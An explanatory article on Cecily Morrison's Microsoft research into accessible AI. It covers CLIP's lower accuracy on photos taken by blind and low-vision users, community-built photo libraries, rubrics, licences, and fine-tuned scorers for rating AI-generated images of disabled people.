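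Morrison (2023) and her co-authors present the app as a case study in designing the "teaching loop", in which a person gives examples and finds out whether they worked. Massiceti was the lead machine learning engineer and, by Microsoft's account, a senior researcher at the Cambridge laboratory. She, Thieme, Grayson and Morrison were still publishing together in April 2026, with *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Faia Marques and colleagues, 2026).

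Unlike the PeopleLens, Find My Things reached the public as a feature of Seeing AI, Microsoft's free app that describes text, people and objects to blind users. Its release shows that the method can run on an ordinary phone, but not how many people have taught the app to recognize an object or how often it finds what they have lost.

### Testing CLIP on blind people's pictures

While Find My Things learned from its users, many other tools relied on large models trained on pictures from the web. One of the most widely used was CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images to match pictures with text. CLIP identifies an object by comparing the picture with a list of possible labels and picking the closest match, so it needs no examples of the object beforehand.

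Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*. On average, the models were 15.0 percentage points less accurate on pictures taken by blind or low-vision people than on pictures from the web. The gap was 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the worst.

The researchers then used ORBIT to compare how well CLIP identified objects that assist blind people, such as white canes, and everyday objects. CLIP chose from 20 objects each time, so random guessing would have been right 5% of the time.

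| Type of object | Accuracy, object alone | Accuracy, with clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Used only by blind people | 36.5% | 22.6% |
| All disability objects | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Other objects | 58.9% | 50.9% |

Clutter lowered CLIP's score by 16 points on disability objects but only 8 on the others. The objects it recognized worst included braille note-takers, talking-book players and the sensors that beep when a cup is full.

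The training data was part of the cause. Massiceti and colleagues searched the captions of three large image collections and found that disability objects came up 16 to 17 times less often than other objects. That ratio may be too high because it is an average per search term. The team used up to 15 terms for each disability object and two for each other object, so rare terms could have pulled the disability average down. Still, versions trained on more data had a similar gap, which suggests that collecting more web pictures of the same kind would not close it.

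Picture quality also affected CLIP's accuracy, especially poor lighting and partly hidden objects. CLIP was about 7 points less accurate when labels described an object's material, such as "plastic", than when they described its colour, even though a blind person is more likely to know the material.

These results come from versions of CLIP available by 2023, and newer models may do better. The researchers also found similar failures in examples from three systems built on CLIP, including the image generator DALL-E 2.

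The remedy they tested resembled the method in Find My Things. They gave CLIP five pictures of each object, averaged the features it extracted, and matched each new picture to the nearest average. This worked better than having a language model write descriptions of the objects. It also narrowed the gap between disability objects and others, but only in some conditions.

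## AI images of disability, and her present role

Morrison's team next turned from AI that recognises pictures to AI that makes them. Like CLIP, image generators learn largely from pictures on the web. Earlier research found that the generators tended to show disabled people as sad, lonely or inactive, and to give equipment more prominence than the person using it. In a review for Microsoft, two disability experts examined images generated from 662 prompts covering ten types of disability. They found higher rates of defects in images of dwarfism and of blindness or low vision.

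To fix this, the team asked disability organisations to decide what a good picture looks like. Thieme and colleagues worked for three months with one organisation for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya and one for people with dwarfism in the United States. Each organisation received payment and had a project lead who spent three days a week on the work. Staff from all three co-authored the paper.

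### Building a Community Library

Each organisation produced a Community Library, a set of 400 annotated photographs that shows how its members wish to be portrayed. When the researchers asked colleagues directly about good representation, they got abstract answers, such as independence, with little sense of how these would look, so they began with pictures. Each lead chose about ten photographs and explained what made each one good. The lead then chose the most important themes by laying out an imaginary magazine with a cover and about five features, and discussed these with members.

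At a workshop with 16 blind or partially sighted people from Nairobi, some worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, but they also saw that leaving such pictures out would exclude rural members. The lead suggested asking people in the countryside. He had assumed that blind people did not farm, but he met many who did and added farming to the library. Of the two dwarfism organisations, the Kenyan one wanted to show professional achievement and leadership, while the American one wanted to make everyday work look normal and emphasised family and celebration.

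The researchers suggested five themes, each with four sub-themes of about 20 photographs, so that no single subject would dominate a model trained on them. That number did not suit every subject. The organisation for blind people found only seven pictures of work in the digital economy, and graduation needs fewer pictures than work does. Photographs of children required a guardian's consent, so the American organisation asked adult members to donate pictures from their own childhoods.

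The lead wrote down why each photograph represented the community well. OpenAI's GPT-4o used the photograph and this explanation to write a prompt for an image generator. The lead also drew labelled boxes around the important parts of the photograph to help a model connect words with what they refer to. The leads found the labelling confusing because they did not know what would be useful to an AI system. In an interview with the AI publication Forward Future, Morrison describes a photograph of a politician of short stature using adapted furniture, in which the boxes marked general items such as a wall clock and a coat hanger.

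The team then limited the boxes to people or animals and objects relevant to the community, with at most five per photograph. The choices improved, though leads still labelled a footstool in some pictures and missed it in others. After members who donated photographs asked the American lead who would decide how to describe them, she wrote her own template for the labels, covering age, gender, culture or race, type of dwarfism and activity.

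### Written rubrics

A library shows what good pictures look like but does not score new ones. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tested written checklists for scoring them in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. Morrison and her co-authors held hour-long online workshops with 10 blind or low vision people in the UK and 17 people from the southern Indian states of Tamil Nadu and Kerala. Each group discussed two objects that mattered to it, such as a guide cane, a drum or a racing boat.

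Participants cared about whether an object would work and whether people might mistake it for something else. Their rubric for a guide cane requires a stick about five feet long with white sections and a tip, and rules out curved handles, wooden walking sticks and candy-cane stripes. An image has to meet every criterion to pass. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write a rubric for a braille notetaker, it included a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. The workshops also recorded preferences that a factual description could not supply. For example, braille notetakers can have an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, and participants preferred pictures that showed a braille keyboard.

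The researchers made 50 images of each object with five image generators and graded them by hand. The pass rate was 40% for guide canes, 8% for braille notetakers and zero for boats. They then had GPT-4o grade the same images, and its grades matched theirs on 78% to 88% of them, depending on the object.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because few images deserved to pass. For five of the six objects, rejecting every image would have matched the human verdict at least as often as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o also passed 17% of the boats. It agreed with the human marker 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% on whether braille dots were validly arranged. Many of the criteria it handled badly were very important to participants.

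### Licences for the photographs

The Community Libraries contain recognisable photographs of disabled people, including children, and publishing them carries risks. People have taken pictures of disabled people without permission and used them for ridicule. Choksi, Huda and colleagues therefore helped the same three organisations write their own terms of use (*Terms of Care*, 2026). After an interview and a 90-minute class on copyright and data, each lead spent an hour assembling a licence from separate clauses on credit, permitted and forbidden uses, and community values.

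All three started from CC BY-SA, a standard Creative Commons licence. It lets anyone reuse and adapt a work if they credit its owner and share their adaptations on the same terms. The organisations then added different conditions:

- **Vision impairment, Kenya:** The licence allows AI training and research but forbids altering the photographs. The lead knew of pictures of disabled people that others had turned into memes.
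- **Short stature, Kenya:** The licence allows a wide range of uses but forbids surveillance, discriminatory profiling and attempts to identify people.
- **Dwarfism, United States:** The licence forbids use in the media, in entertainment, by for-profit organisations and in any pharmaceutical setting, including medical research. The organisation says its members do not wish to be "altered or changed".

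Some of these conditions conflict with the underlying CC BY-SA licence, which permits alteration and commercial use. Users would need to know which text takes priority. Read literally, the American terms would also exclude most companies that make image generators, including Microsoft.

The leads were more worried about enforcement. One asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would respect them, and whether checking was his job or that of Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and AI models. Choksi and colleagues accept that a licence cannot prevent misuse. They suggest that such websites record who uses a dataset and help communities get misused material taken down. According to *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), each organisation also controls who can access its library on Hugging Face. That control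 probably protects the photographs better than the wording of the licence does, although somebody with access could still pass them on.

### The Community Scorer

The same paper, for which Morrison is a corresponding author, describes how the team used the libraries to build Community Scorers. Each is a model trained on one community's ratings to assess how well AI-generated images portray that community.

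The researchers gave 100 prompts from each library to three image generators: Google's Imagen-4-Ultra, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. They aimed for 300 images per community, which the project lead rated from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Comparing images with each other worked less well than it had for the neurologists in Assess MS, who judged a single quality. The leads might have to choose between an image that made a disabled adult look like a child and one that left out the disability, and they could not consistently say which was worse.

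The team then used the ratings to fine-tune Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small Microsoft model that accepts images and text. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, took less than three and a half hours per community on one graphics processor. To test the result, the researchers wrote 40 simpler prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking". The same leads rated the new images, 90 to 120 per community.

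The main measure of success was Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. For every pair of images, it checks whether the model and the lead put them in the same order. If C is the number of pairs in the same order and D the number in opposite orders, then, leaving aside ties:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A tau of 1 means the rankings match completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A tau of 0.50 means the rankings agree on 75% of pairs, and a tau of 0.22 means they agree on 61%.

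| Community | Community Scorer | LLaVAScore | Phi-4 without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Short stature, Kenya | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| Dwarfism, United States | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

LLaVAScore, which uses a model to rate how well an image matches its prompt, was the best existing measure overall. But CAIRE, which measures cultural relevance, did slightly better for the Kenyan blind community, at 0.17. A popular measure based on CLIP scored only 0.02 to 0.13.

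Fine-tuning clearly helped, since all three scorers beat the original Phi-4 by a statistically significant margin. Their lead over LLaVAScore was not significant for any community after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. The claim in the paper's abstract that the scorers match community ratings "significantly better" than other widely used measures is therefore too strong. The scorers did better than LLaVAScore in all three communities, so the advantage may well be real, but establishing it would take more images.

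The researchers also tried the scorers as filters, keeping only images with a score of 4 or 5. The original Phi-4 let nearly everything through, including 95% to 100% of the images that the leads had rated 1 or 2. The Community Scorers let through only 20% to 50% of these and kept 69% to 90% of the good ones. Losing some good images matters little if the generator can quickly make more. But to spare the leads, the researchers had already screened out many of the worst pictures, including those showing blind people in blindfolds and people with dwarfism with pointed ears. They warn that the scorers are not validated for detecting extreme harms.

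### One rater per community

Each scorer learned from one person's ratings. The researchers argue that this person, the project lead, has the authority to speak for the community. The lead for blind people in Kenya, for instance, held the workshop in Nairobi and then consulted more than 50 people while visiting schools and other places around the country. Averaging ratings from people who had not taken part in those discussions could lose what the community had agreed.

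This is a good argument about who should decide, but it does not show that other members would rate the images the same way. The consultations were about real photographs, and nobody else rated the AI-generated ones. The same lead also rated the test images, so the results measure how well a scorer predicts that lead's ratings. Members may disagree quite often, since Johnson and colleagues found disagreement on a third of the images in the rubric workshops. Choksi and colleagues also note that only two of the three leads belonged to the disability community they represented, so one scorer reflects the judgment of someone outside that community.

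To check consistency, the researchers had the lead for the Kenyan blind community rate some images again six months later. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scorer's agreement with the lead was 0.24. The researchers think the lead had become more observant, because some ratings fell after the lead noticed a blindfold or a cane used wrongly. If so, the scorer learned partly from mistakes that the lead would now correct. Asking several other community members to rate a sample of the images would be an easy way to check the lead's ratings, and the lead could still have the final say.

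### Her present role and views

Microsoft described Morrison in an early profile as a researcher in human-computer interaction. By the COVID-19 pandemic she was a principal researcher in the company's Future of Work community, according to Barnard College. She also received an MBE in the Queen's Birthday Honours for services to inclusive design. Microsoft reported the award when she was 39. The year was probably 2019 or 2020, since she graduated from college in 2002 and the report appears above an item from May 2019 in Microsoft's *News & features*.

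She is now a senior principal research manager who works on equitable AI and co-leads the Teachable AI Experience team. Her Microsoft Research page and the rubric paper from June 2026 list her in Cambridge, but the Community Library paper from April 2026 and the licensing paper from November list her in Boston. None of them explains the difference. In the Forward Future interview, she describes starting a day at home with a 6 am meeting that includes colleagues in the UK and Australia. If she were in Boston, it would be late morning in Britain, so she may be working for the Cambridge laboratory from the United States.

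In the same interview, Morrison says that AI research "is not all about the models". She argues that developers cannot choose the right training data until they have defined a good result and found a way to measure it at scale, and that communities should help with both. She also objects to the common engineering approach of solving "the easy 80%" of a problem and working out later how to include everyone else, because it leaves many people underserved. She says that having a very capable child with a significant disability reminds her daily that marginalised communities cannot wait. Her larger worry is an "AI divide" that makes some people and countries more prosperous than others.

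Her team's method is hard to extend to everyone. Each scorer required a funded organisation, months of a lead's time and about 300 ratings, and Johnson and colleagues point out that the companies behind these models would have to consider thousands of communities. Those with no organisation to represent them would probably wait longest for a scorer. The rated images also came from three generators, and Thieme and colleagues note that other generators make different mistakes.
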